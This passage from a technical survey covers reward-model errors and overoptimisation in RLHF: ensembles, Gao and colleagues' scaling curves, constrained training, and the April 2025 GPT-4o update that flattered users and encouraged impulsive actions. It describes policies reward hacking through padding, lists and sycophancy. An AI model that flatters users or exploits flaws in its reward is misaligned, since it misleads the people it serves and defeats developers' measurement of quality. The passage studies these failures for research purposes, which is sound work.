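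More data would reduce these errors, but it would not remove a bias that the labellers share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal reward model with no sampling noise and shows that if raters favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward does too. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Careful instructions may not prevent such biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from a language model following a written constitution. The constitution explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model still rewarded it.

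The best-known bias is toward long answers, and it is hard to correct because long answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, but that an uncorrected reward model's scores flatten out beyond roughly 100 tokens. Removing all effect of length from the score would therefore remove some of the true reward. The paper also cites work in which training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy increased the other, so these may not be separate errors.

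If the reward models for helpfulness and honesty both overrate long answers, their errors will be correlated. This can distort developers' measurements of the trade-off between the two goals.

### How errors distort gains and correlations

In the earlier invented example with normally distributed rewards, each true reward r has a variance of 1 among the base policy's responses to a prompt, and the KL budget is 2. In this version, the developers see only a proxy reward p = r + e, where the error e is independent of r and also has a variance of 1.

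The proxy reward has a variance of 2. Training on it raises the average proxy reward by 2/β, at a divergence of 1/β², so a budget of 2 means β = 0.71. The covariance between r and p is 1, because the error contributes nothing to it. The gains are therefore

$$\Delta p = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\beta} = \frac{2}{0.71} = 2.83, \qquad \Delta r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,p)}{\beta} = \frac{1}{0.71} = 1.41$$

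The gain measured by the proxy is 2.83, but the true gain is half that. Exact scores would have given a true gain of 2. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) shows that, for normal rewards with independent normal errors, the true share of the measured gain is the true reward variance divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. A proxy for which the two variances are equal would still rank 75% of random pairs correctly, so a proxy can have fairly good pairwise accuracy and still overstate the gain by a factor of two.

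Real reward models follow this rule only loosely. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each as the gold reward model, the stand-in for the true reward. Proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different results. With one gold model, almost every proxy eventually made the gold score fall, which cannot happen when errors are independent and normal.

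A second objective brings in the correlation. Let both proxies have errors of variance 1, and write c for the correlation between the true rewards and s for the correlation between the errors. The covariance between the proxies is c + s and each has a variance of 2, so the measured correlation is

$$\frac{c + s}{2}$$

If the errors are independent, s is 0 and the measured correlation is half the true one. A true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4, and −0.8 appears as −0.4, so both agreement and conflict between objectives look weaker than they are.

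Shared errors can reverse the sign of the measured correlation. If the true correlation is −0.5 and the errors are correlated at 0.9, perhaps because both reward models score long answers too highly, the measured correlation is (−0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.2. Conflicting objectives would therefore appear to agree mildly.

The next table shows the results of training on these proxies with the same KL budget. The true correlation is −0.5 in every row. Each cell gives the reported change, then the true change.

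| Errors | Measured correlation | Second reward, training only on the first | Each reward, training on both equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.50 | −1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Independent | −0.25 | −0.71, −0.71 | 1.73, 0.58 |
| Correlated at 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.57, −0.71 | 2.19, 0.46 |

With independent errors, the measured correlation is wrong but the measured side effect is right, because training on the first proxy exploits errors unrelated to the second reward model's. With shared errors, a developer who trains only for helpfulness might measure a 0.57 rise in harmlessness when it has actually fallen by 0.71. Training on both proxies improves both true rewards, but by about a fifth of the measured gain.

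Measured correlations between human ratings have the same problem. If the rating errors in HelpSteer2 were independent, the measured correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness would require an error variance below 7% of the true variance. Given how often labellers disagree, it seems more likely that someone who overrates an answer's correctness tends to overrate its helpfulness too.

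### Averaging several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a version of this. They first showed that the true reward lost by training on a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's typical error:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p}[r]\big| \;\le\; C_\beta \cdot \mathrm{sd}(r) \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[(p - r)^2\big]}$$

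Here π* is the optimal policy for the true reward, π_p is the optimal policy for the proxy, and the constant depends on the KL penalty. Averaging n independent errors divides their typical size by √n. The gap in true reward between π* and a policy trained on the averaged proxy therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from the same distribution, that rewards are bounded and that training reaches the optimum. Most importantly, it assumes that the reward models are right on average about every response. A hundred models that all overrate long answers violate this assumption. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this and leave systematic bias to future work.

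The invented example shows how much this assumption matters. The table gives the true gain from training on an average of n reward models, each with an error variance of 1, when they share none, half or nine tenths of that variance. With exact scores, the gain would be 2.00.

| Reward models averaged | Nothing shared | Half shared | Nine tenths shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
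| 5 | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.44 |
| 25 | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

Averaging five reward models recovers most of the loss if their errors are independent. If the models share nine tenths of their error variance, averaging any number of them recovers very little, and the gain estimated from the average is still 2.76.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in conditions that favour them. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as the gold reward model and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, either as they were or with a random 25% flipped. (They chose 25% to match the usual rate of disagreement between annotators. On the simple assumptions above, flipping 25% of labels would actually give a disagreement rate of 37.5%,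 so their noise is on the harsh side.)

They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling and no label noise, all three improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. The plain average still led to overoptimisation in this setting, but the two more cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which substantially reduced performance.

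Plain averaging failed to prevent overoptimisation even though the noise was random, probably because the five reward models were not independent in the theorem's sense. They had the same pretraining and learned from the same dataset, including the same flipped labels, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Averaging over seeds cannot correct errors that come from the shared data.

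### Errors that averaging leaves behind

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, so their data could contain human biases. Ensembles helped too, especially when their members differed in pretraining. In best-of-n sampling for summaries with the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat the base policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

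A larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored these comparisons, so it may have shared the ensembles' mistakes. The researchers therefore also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. Its ratings also showed that ensembles helped, but they showed more overoptimisation than the larger reward model's scores had.

They then looked for changes that every member of the ensemble had rewarded. Lists appeared in about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data, preferred and rejected alike, but in about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. These changes took the policy far outside the range of the training data, where all the reward models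 extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Because the models agreed, a penalty for disagreement could not have helped much.

The factual accuracy result suggests that shared errors can also make compatible objectives appear to conflict. If a quality score overrates long summaries and an accuracy score overrates short ones, their errors will be negatively correlated. In the invented example, a true correlation of 0.5 and an error correlation of −0.9 would give a measured correlation of −0.2. A developer might then spend a lot of effort balancing two objectives that are positively correlated.

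Sycophancy also seems to be widespread. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. All five showed sycophancy when the user did make a suggestion, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

Later work on ensembles has often tried to reduce the computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that share one network among several scoring heads or average the models' parameters instead of their scores. Sharing more of the network saves computation but seems unlikely to make the errors more independent. Adding a different kind of reward model does not always help either. Zhang and colleagues averaged an ordinary reward model with one that scored several attributes. The gold score rose steadily with PPO, but with best-of-n sampling the combination did worse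 than the ordinary reward model alone because the attribute model was weak. They also tested an earlier method that scores length separately, and the gold score still fell under PPO, so length was evidently not the only error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured how much an ensemble's errors overlap. They convert the overlap into an effective number of judges:

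$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an error correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure might be better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. Any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four models share.

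A separate test on school mathematics problems compared five ways of combining five judges with using the best judge alone. Averaging the five selected slightly better answers than single judges did and overstated the quality of those answers less. No other rule chose detectably better answers than the average, which differs from what Coste and colleagues found. However, the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

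Afrin and Shihab also proved that a shared error cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer. No such program exists for open-ended requests, and another learned judge may be a poor substitute. In their tests, the rankings from two learned judges of different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

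## Overoptimisation when several reward models are combined

In the normal example, noisy scores reduced the true gain but never reversed it, so more training would always have improved the model. With real reward models, however, training past some point raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

### How a proxy can rise while the true reward falls

Suppose training always reaches the optimal policy for a proxy reward p, and the developers weaken the KL penalty slightly. Responses that score above the policy's current average become more likely and the rest become less likely, in proportion to the difference. The average true reward r therefore changes at the rate

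$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r, p)$$

where the covariance is taken over the responses the policy gives now, not the ones the base policy gave. If p is the true reward, this covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so pursuing the reward harder cannot lower it. (Training can still fail for other reasons, such as a bad learning rate.) If p is the true reward plus an error, the covariance is the variance of r plus the covariance between r and the error. The true reward starts to fall once the responses with the most flattering errors are bad enough to outweigh that variance.

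In an invented example, a model gives a short answer 60% of the time, a full answer 39% of the time, and an answer so long that its point is hard to find 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Labellers mostly compare short answers with full ones, so the reward model learns that longer is better and scores the three answers 0, 1 and 2. It ranks 96% of random pairs of different answers correctly, which is excellent by the usual test.

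| KL penalty β | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward with exact scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 1/4 | 2.31 | 1.56 | −0.16 | 0.97 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.61, with β near 0.65. At first, training mostly replaces short answers with full ones, which is an improvement. Once most of the short answers are gone, it mostly replaces full answers with very long ones. At β = 0.25, the model gives the very long answer 58% of the time.

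*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. On those outputs, the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved an exact expression for the difference between the last two columns. Training on the proxy amounts to taking the policy that exact scores would have produced, π*, and multiplying each response's probability by exp((p − r)/β). Their result can be written as

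$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p}[r] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(r,\; \frac{\exp\big((p-r)/\beta\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\exp\big((p-r)/\beta\big)\big]}\right)$$

Before rescaling, an error in the reward model multiplies an answer's probability by exp(error/β), so larger errors and weaker penalties (smaller β) both increase the distortion, and their effects compound. The reward model overrates the very long answer by 3, which multiplies its probability by 20 when β is 1 and by about 160,000 when β is 1/4. The shortfall in true reward rises from 0.07 to 1.14 between these two settings.

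The researchers conclude that the gap grows with larger errors and weaker penalties, but this does not hold when the error is unrelated to the true reward. The covariance is then zero, and so is the gap, whatever the error's size. Overoptimisation occurs only when errors favour bad responses. In the normal example with independent errors, a β of 0.71 gave a true gain of 1.41. Exact scores would have given the same gain at that β with half the divergence from the base policy, so the errors added divergence without improving the true reward.

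### Gao and colleagues' curves

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by PPO with no KL penalty, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

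Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more gradual.

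The researchers found both curves by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fitted, rather than by deriving them from a theory. They note that the second probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using data for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as reflecting different kinds of failure. Under their assumptions, independent noise like that in the normal example only lowers a and cannot make the true reward start to fall. They therefore attribute most of b to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as the very long answers.

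Larger reward models had smaller values of b. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons no reward model did much better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, presumably because it started better, but both peaked at about the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the curve, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

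The experiments used one kind of prompt and one family of models. They also left out the labellers' own biases, because the gold reward model is right by definition.

### More data and more rounds

Later work supports the curves fairly well, with some revisions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues corrected the first term. With exact scores, the best possible gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the base policy and the new one. This gain is proportional to d when rewards are normally distributed. For other rewards without heavy tails, it is at most a multiple of d.

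Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model simple enough to count as a toy task: choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution, using noisy comparisons. The best of N draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. A KL budget of K is roughly enough to pick the best of exp(K) responses, so it allows a gain of about √(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed

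$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and q is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget much larger than log(qM) has nothing left to buy and only gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach closely followed √(log M), with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. The fit was only slightly worse when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

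This toy result carried over to language models surprisingly well. But the researchers tested it only by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, without training any policies or using human labels.

Another way to postpone the fall is to collect fresh labels on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and start again. Gao and colleagues calculated from their second curve that if k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four.

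Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at divergences above about 200 and ended below its starting value. In later rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tested. Training each new reward model on the pooled labels from every round worked best.

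The diminishing returns fit Gao and colleagues' prediction, but that prediction assumed each round would continue from the previous round's policy. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting from the base policy each round and keeping only the improved reward model. When they continued from the previous policy instead, a run that had overoptimised badly did not recover, even with a better reward model. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

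### Two objectives with different turning points

A developer optimising a single objective can stop at the turning point if they know where it is. When there are two objectives, their turning points may be in different places, for example if one has far more preference data or a larger reward model than the other.

This invented example uses Gao and colleagues' first curve. Objectives A and B both have a = 1. A has b = 0.1, so its true reward is d(1 − 0.1d). B has b = 0.25, so its true reward is d(1 − 0.25d). A single training run improves both proxies, each of which equals d for simplicity. The true reward therefore peaks at d = 5 for A and d = 2 for B.

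| Distance d | Proxy A | Proxy B | True A | True B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.10 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 | −1.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.40 | −3.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.60 | −8.00 |

Up to d = 2, both true rewards rise, so there is no reason to stop. Between 2 and 5, A still improves while B gets worse, which is a real trade-off, and only the points in this range are undominated in the run. Past 5, both true rewards fall while both proxies keep rising.

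A developer who plots the proxies sees none of this. On the proxies, the policy at d = 8 dominates every other policy in the table, so the Pareto front appears to be that single point. On the true values, the policy at d = 2 dominates the policy at d = 8, because its A is the same and its B is 9 points higher. Hypervolume computed from the proxies would also keep growing, so it would not reveal the problem.

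The developer cannot work out when to stop from the weights alone either. Someone who gives A and B equal weight should stop at d = 2.9, and someone who gives A 80% of the weight should stop at 3.8, but any positive weighting of the two proxies keeps rising for as long as the run continues. Unlike in Deep Sea Treasure, where the only decision is how to choose the weights, the developer also needs some evidence about the true rewards to decide when to stop.

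The illustration borrows the shape of the curve and should not be taken as a forecast. Best-of-n sampling reaches d = 2 with about 150 samples, but it would need about 200 billion to reach d = 5, and Gao and colleagues' data stop at about 3.2. Their curves also describe training on one proxy at a time. When training optimises two, part of the divergence goes on each, and how much they share depends on their correlation. (Adding rewards together can also fail when each one is valid, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found when a reward for brevity crowded out correct answers.)

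If a developer could hold B's proxy at 2 while letting A's rise to 5, these curves would give 2.50 for A and 1.00 for B, which is better than any result in the table. Constrained training is based on this idea of limiting one proxy while another rises.

### Stopping each reward at its own turning point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimisation in a language model trained with two rewards. They used GPT-2, which was already small and old in 2023. Its task was to write the next line of an everyday conversation from DailyDialog, a dataset of dialogues between people. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the line in the dataset, with some credit for synonyms. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and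 0 otherwise.

The researchers used an evaluation score, built from six other automatic metrics, in place of human ratings. Three measure overlap with the words of the transcript, and three measure the length and variety of the model's text.

They first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased, which gave a separate turning point for each reward. To find a joint turning point, they used the data from these runs to plot the evaluation score against both rewards at once. They fitted a degree-ten polynomial surface to the points and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. The joint turning point differed from the pair of separate ones.

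The usual method fixes the weights on the rewards and lets the scores end up wherever they may. Constrained training fixes targets for the scores and adjusts the weights as it goes. If METEOR is below its target, its weight rises, and if METEOR is above the target, its weight falls. In the most successful version the weight can become negative, which pulls the score back down. The targets were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The researchers compared four ways of using them:

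| Requirement for each reward | What else training optimises | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to its target | Closeness to the base policy | Best evaluation score at the end |
| At least its target | Closeness to the base policy | Almost as good, but intent drifted past its turning point |
| At most its target | A weighted sum of the rewards | Worse, with unstable training |
| A fixed penalty for missing the target | Nothing | Worse than the best two |

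The best two also beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers used ten trial runs to choose PPO's weights and ten to find the turning points. When they trained for three times as long, the version with exact targets held up better than ordinary PPO, as we would expect if fixed weights are only right for a particular length of run.

Next, they lowered and raised the targets by 10%, and found that even errors this small mattered. With lower targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the model met them sooner and could go back to staying close to the base policy, but it levelled off at a lower value. With higher targets, the divergence had little influence on training, which pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful and lowered the evaluation score. Targets set at the joint turning point also worked better than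 targets set at the two separate turning points.

Finding the targets took many runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts them during a single run, guided by the evaluation score. It reached a strong score with much less computation, although some searches settled on a local optimum. They caution that only a small range of target pairs was achievable in this task, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair.

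This is the closest existing experiment to the two-objective illustration, and the constrained method worked. But there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

The evaluation score is the biggest problem. The researchers picked its metrics so that it would rise and then fall as each reward increased, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what to do when turning points exist, but weak evidence about whether they exist for human judgements or where they are. Neither reward was a reward model trained on preferences.

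The joint turning point is also uncertain, because it is the peak of a fitted surface and no run had reached it. The data came from runs that each optimised a single reward, so the surface between their paths was interpolated, and a degree-ten polynomial can bend a lot where data are sparse. The better result with joint targets is some evidence that the fit was roughly right.

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that the correlation between rewards has a significant effect on the turning points, but they used only one pair of rewards and one dataset, and never varied the correlation. Their explanation is plausible. Suppose true quality is −(m − 1)² − (i − 1)², where m and i are the two scores and both start at 0. Quality is highest when both scores are 1. If training on m alone doesn't change i, quality peaks at m = 1. If i rises by half as much as m, quality peaks at m = 1.2, so the turning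 point found by training on m alone is 20% too high.

However, the turning points can also differ without any correlation. If we add the term 0.4(m − 1)(i − 1) to the quality formula, how much one score contributes to quality depends on the other. The best point is still m = 1 and i = 1, but a run that trains on m and leaves i at 0 now peaks at m = 0.8. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to change the correlation and keep everything else the same.

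The researchers acknowledge that constrained training also needs some access to the true objective. The targets are scores on a particular proxy reward model, so a developer who retrains that model has to find the targets again.

### Can several attributes make cheating harder?

Adding a second reward model may reduce overoptimisation, even though it also adds something else that can go wrong. A response that exploits flaws in one score may do worse on another, so a policy that has to do well on all of them has fewer flaws to exploit. For example, padding might raise a response's helpfulness score, but a score for verbosity could count against it.

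Zhang and colleagues make this argument and tested it with a reward model that has two outputs on one shared network. One output is an ordinary overall score, learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The other predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training the two outputs together, rather than averaging two separate models, is supposed to let each improve the other.

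A policy with 2 billion parameters was optimised against the overall score, and its outputs were scored with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With an ordinary reward model, PPO produced the familiar pattern in which the proxy score rose while the gold score rose slowly and then fell. With joint training, the gold score kept rising. It also kept rising with best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, and when the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data.

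The jointly trained model was also more accurate on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses:

| Reward model | Accuracy with 400,000 preference pairs | Accuracy with 40,000 preference pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0 | 65.2 |
| Best earlier method tested | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Jointly trained, overall score only | 72.8 | 71.0 |

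Joint training improved the attribute output even more. With a larger base model and 40,000 preference pairs, its accuracy rose from 66.0 when trained alone to 79.9 when trained jointly.

These results are good, but they do not really support the argument that cheating becomes harder because a policy must satisfy several scores at once. In the table and the experiments above, the policy was optimised against only the overall score. The researchers also tried averaging the overall score with the attribute scores, and this did about as well. So the benefit seems to come from training the reward model on attributes, which improves its internal representation of quality, rather than from requiring the policy to score well on all of them.

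The gold reward model also gave a single overall score, so we do not know whether each attribute kept improving or whether one passed its turning point while the total went up. In the two-objective illustration, the equally weighted total is still rising between d = 2 and d = 2.9, although B is already getting worse. Best-of-n with 405 samples only reaches d = 2.2, so a turning point beyond that would not have shown up.

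More direct evidence comes from image generation. *GenEval* is an automatic check that a picture contains the objects in the prompt, and models trained on it alone tend to drop the background and simplify the scene. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding a reward for human preferences brought back richer scenes. Reward hacking became milder and started later, but it could still dominate if training went on long enough, so the paper still recommends stopping early.

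As with ensembles, a second reward gives little protection against errors that it shares with the first.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of a new reward interfering with an old one is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and started to restore the previous version the next day.

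OpenAI's first explanation, published on 29 April and reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The company trains its models on many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

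Changes that look harmless separately can together make a model flatter users, as an invented example shows. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward scores the candid answer 1 point higher, user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher, and β is 0.1. With 20% of the weight on user feedback, the candid answer leads by 0.4 and the model flatters 2% of the time. With 30%, the lead is 0.1 and the model flatters 27% of the time. With 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and the model gives it 88% of the time. The primary reward is still present and as accurate as before, but user feedback now outweighs it.

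OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI says that it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other measures, in user trials like this one. If people tend to reward agreement, a sycophantic model will get better feedback in the trial, just as sycophantic answers did in training. The trial and the training signal probably shared this error, so a good result in the trial was weak evidence that the true reward had gone up.

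It is less clear that this was overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish the weights, the reward curves or any runs that added one change at a time. The model may have gone past a turning point on the feedback signal, or the new mix of rewards may have favoured flattery from the first step of training. Stopping earlier would help in the first case but much less in the second. OpenAI said it would measure the missing objective by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and would block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

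## Weighted sums and the shape of the front

The best-known lesson from toy multi-objective tasks is that weighted sums cannot find solutions on the concave parts of a Pareto front, even when every reward is exact. The usual demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, where this holds only for policies that do not randomise. Some papers on language models now repeat the lesson, but language models do randomise.

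### Why the weights skip eight treasures

Give treasure a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w. A route that takes t steps to a treasure worth v then scores

$$w\,v - (1-w)\,t$$

The deepest treasure is worth 123 more than the nearest and takes 18 more steps, so it scores higher than the nearest when 123w is greater than 18(1 − w), or when w, the weight on treasure, is above about 0.128. At that threshold the two tie at −0.74, and the best of the other eight scores −2.36. Lowering the weight from there widens the nearest treasure's lead over those eight, and raising it widens the deepest treasure's lead, so none of the eight has the highest score at any weight.

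On a graph of treasure against steps, a straight line from the nearest treasure to the deepest rises by 6.8 per step. The other eight treasures all lie below it, so the front dips between its ends. This shape depends on the treasure values, and Cassimon and colleagues point out that these vary between publications. One later set of values makes the front convex, so two papers that report results on Deep Sea Treasure may have tested quite different problems.

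Experiments on the original values confirm the arithmetic. In *gTLO*, Dornheim (2022) trained a neural network to act on any weighting of the two objectives, using screen images as input. In all ten runs, it ended up with only two treasures, the nearest and the deepest. Dornheim's own method replaces the weights with a treasure threshold, which the agent must meet as quickly as possible. Varying the threshold recovered 98% of the ten solutions on average.

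*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) compares three methods that learn a set of policies. The Radial Algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each of several weightings, found only the two ends of the front. An evolutionary method did slightly better, but the points it found varied a lot from run to run. Only the paper's own method, a network, recovered all ten points on the front. The network takes as input a desired outcome and the number of steps allowed, and it learns from past episodes which actions led to which outcomes. To find better outcomes, the training procedure picks one of the best so far and sets a slightly higher target for one objective.

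### Randomising between two routes

All these comparisons count a method as successful if it finds the ten fixed routes. But a submarine that chooses randomly between two of those routes can earn more on average than one that follows a fixed route of the same average length. Suppose it has a 72% chance of going right and carrying on to the deepest treasure, and otherwise goes down and takes the nearest one. It then takes 14 steps and earns about 90 on average, while the fixed 14-step route earns 50.

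The same method beats the fixed route to every treasure in between. In the table, the randomised policy always takes the same average number of steps as the fixed route.

| Steps | Treasure on the fixed route | Chance of going to the deepest treasure | Average treasure when randomising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 11% | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 22% | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 33% | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 39% | 48.8 |
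| 9 | 16 | 44% | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 67% | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 72% | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 89% | 110.3 |

If only average outcomes matter, the eight fixed routes between the end points are not on the Pareto front, and a weighted sum correctly excludes them. Dornheim gives a hypervolume of 762 for the two end points and 1,155 for all ten routes, the maximum for fixed routes. Randomising between the two end points gives 1,869.

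Randomising may be unacceptable in some settings. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam, where a policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir would be catastrophic for the town below, however good its average. They also expect patients to object if a system picks their medicine at random. Kanazawa and Gupta add that randomised policies are harder to check before deployment because they are unpredictable. These are good reasons to look for fixed policies in such settings, and they make toy tasks with concave fronts worth solving. But the reasons are specific to settings like dams and medicine, and someone who applies the lesson elsewhere needs to check that they still hold.

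### Convexity in general

The argument does not depend on the details of Deep Sea Treasure. Take any two policies with expected rewards V and V′. Run the first with probability p and the second otherwise, and the expected reward is

$$p\,V + (1-p)\,V'$$

As p goes from 0 to 1, this covers the straight line between V and V′. The set of achievable expected rewards is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. At every point on the edge of a convex set, some line (or plane, with more objectives) touches the set without cutting into it. The direction of that line gives a set of weights for which the point is optimal, so every point on the front maximises some weighted sum.

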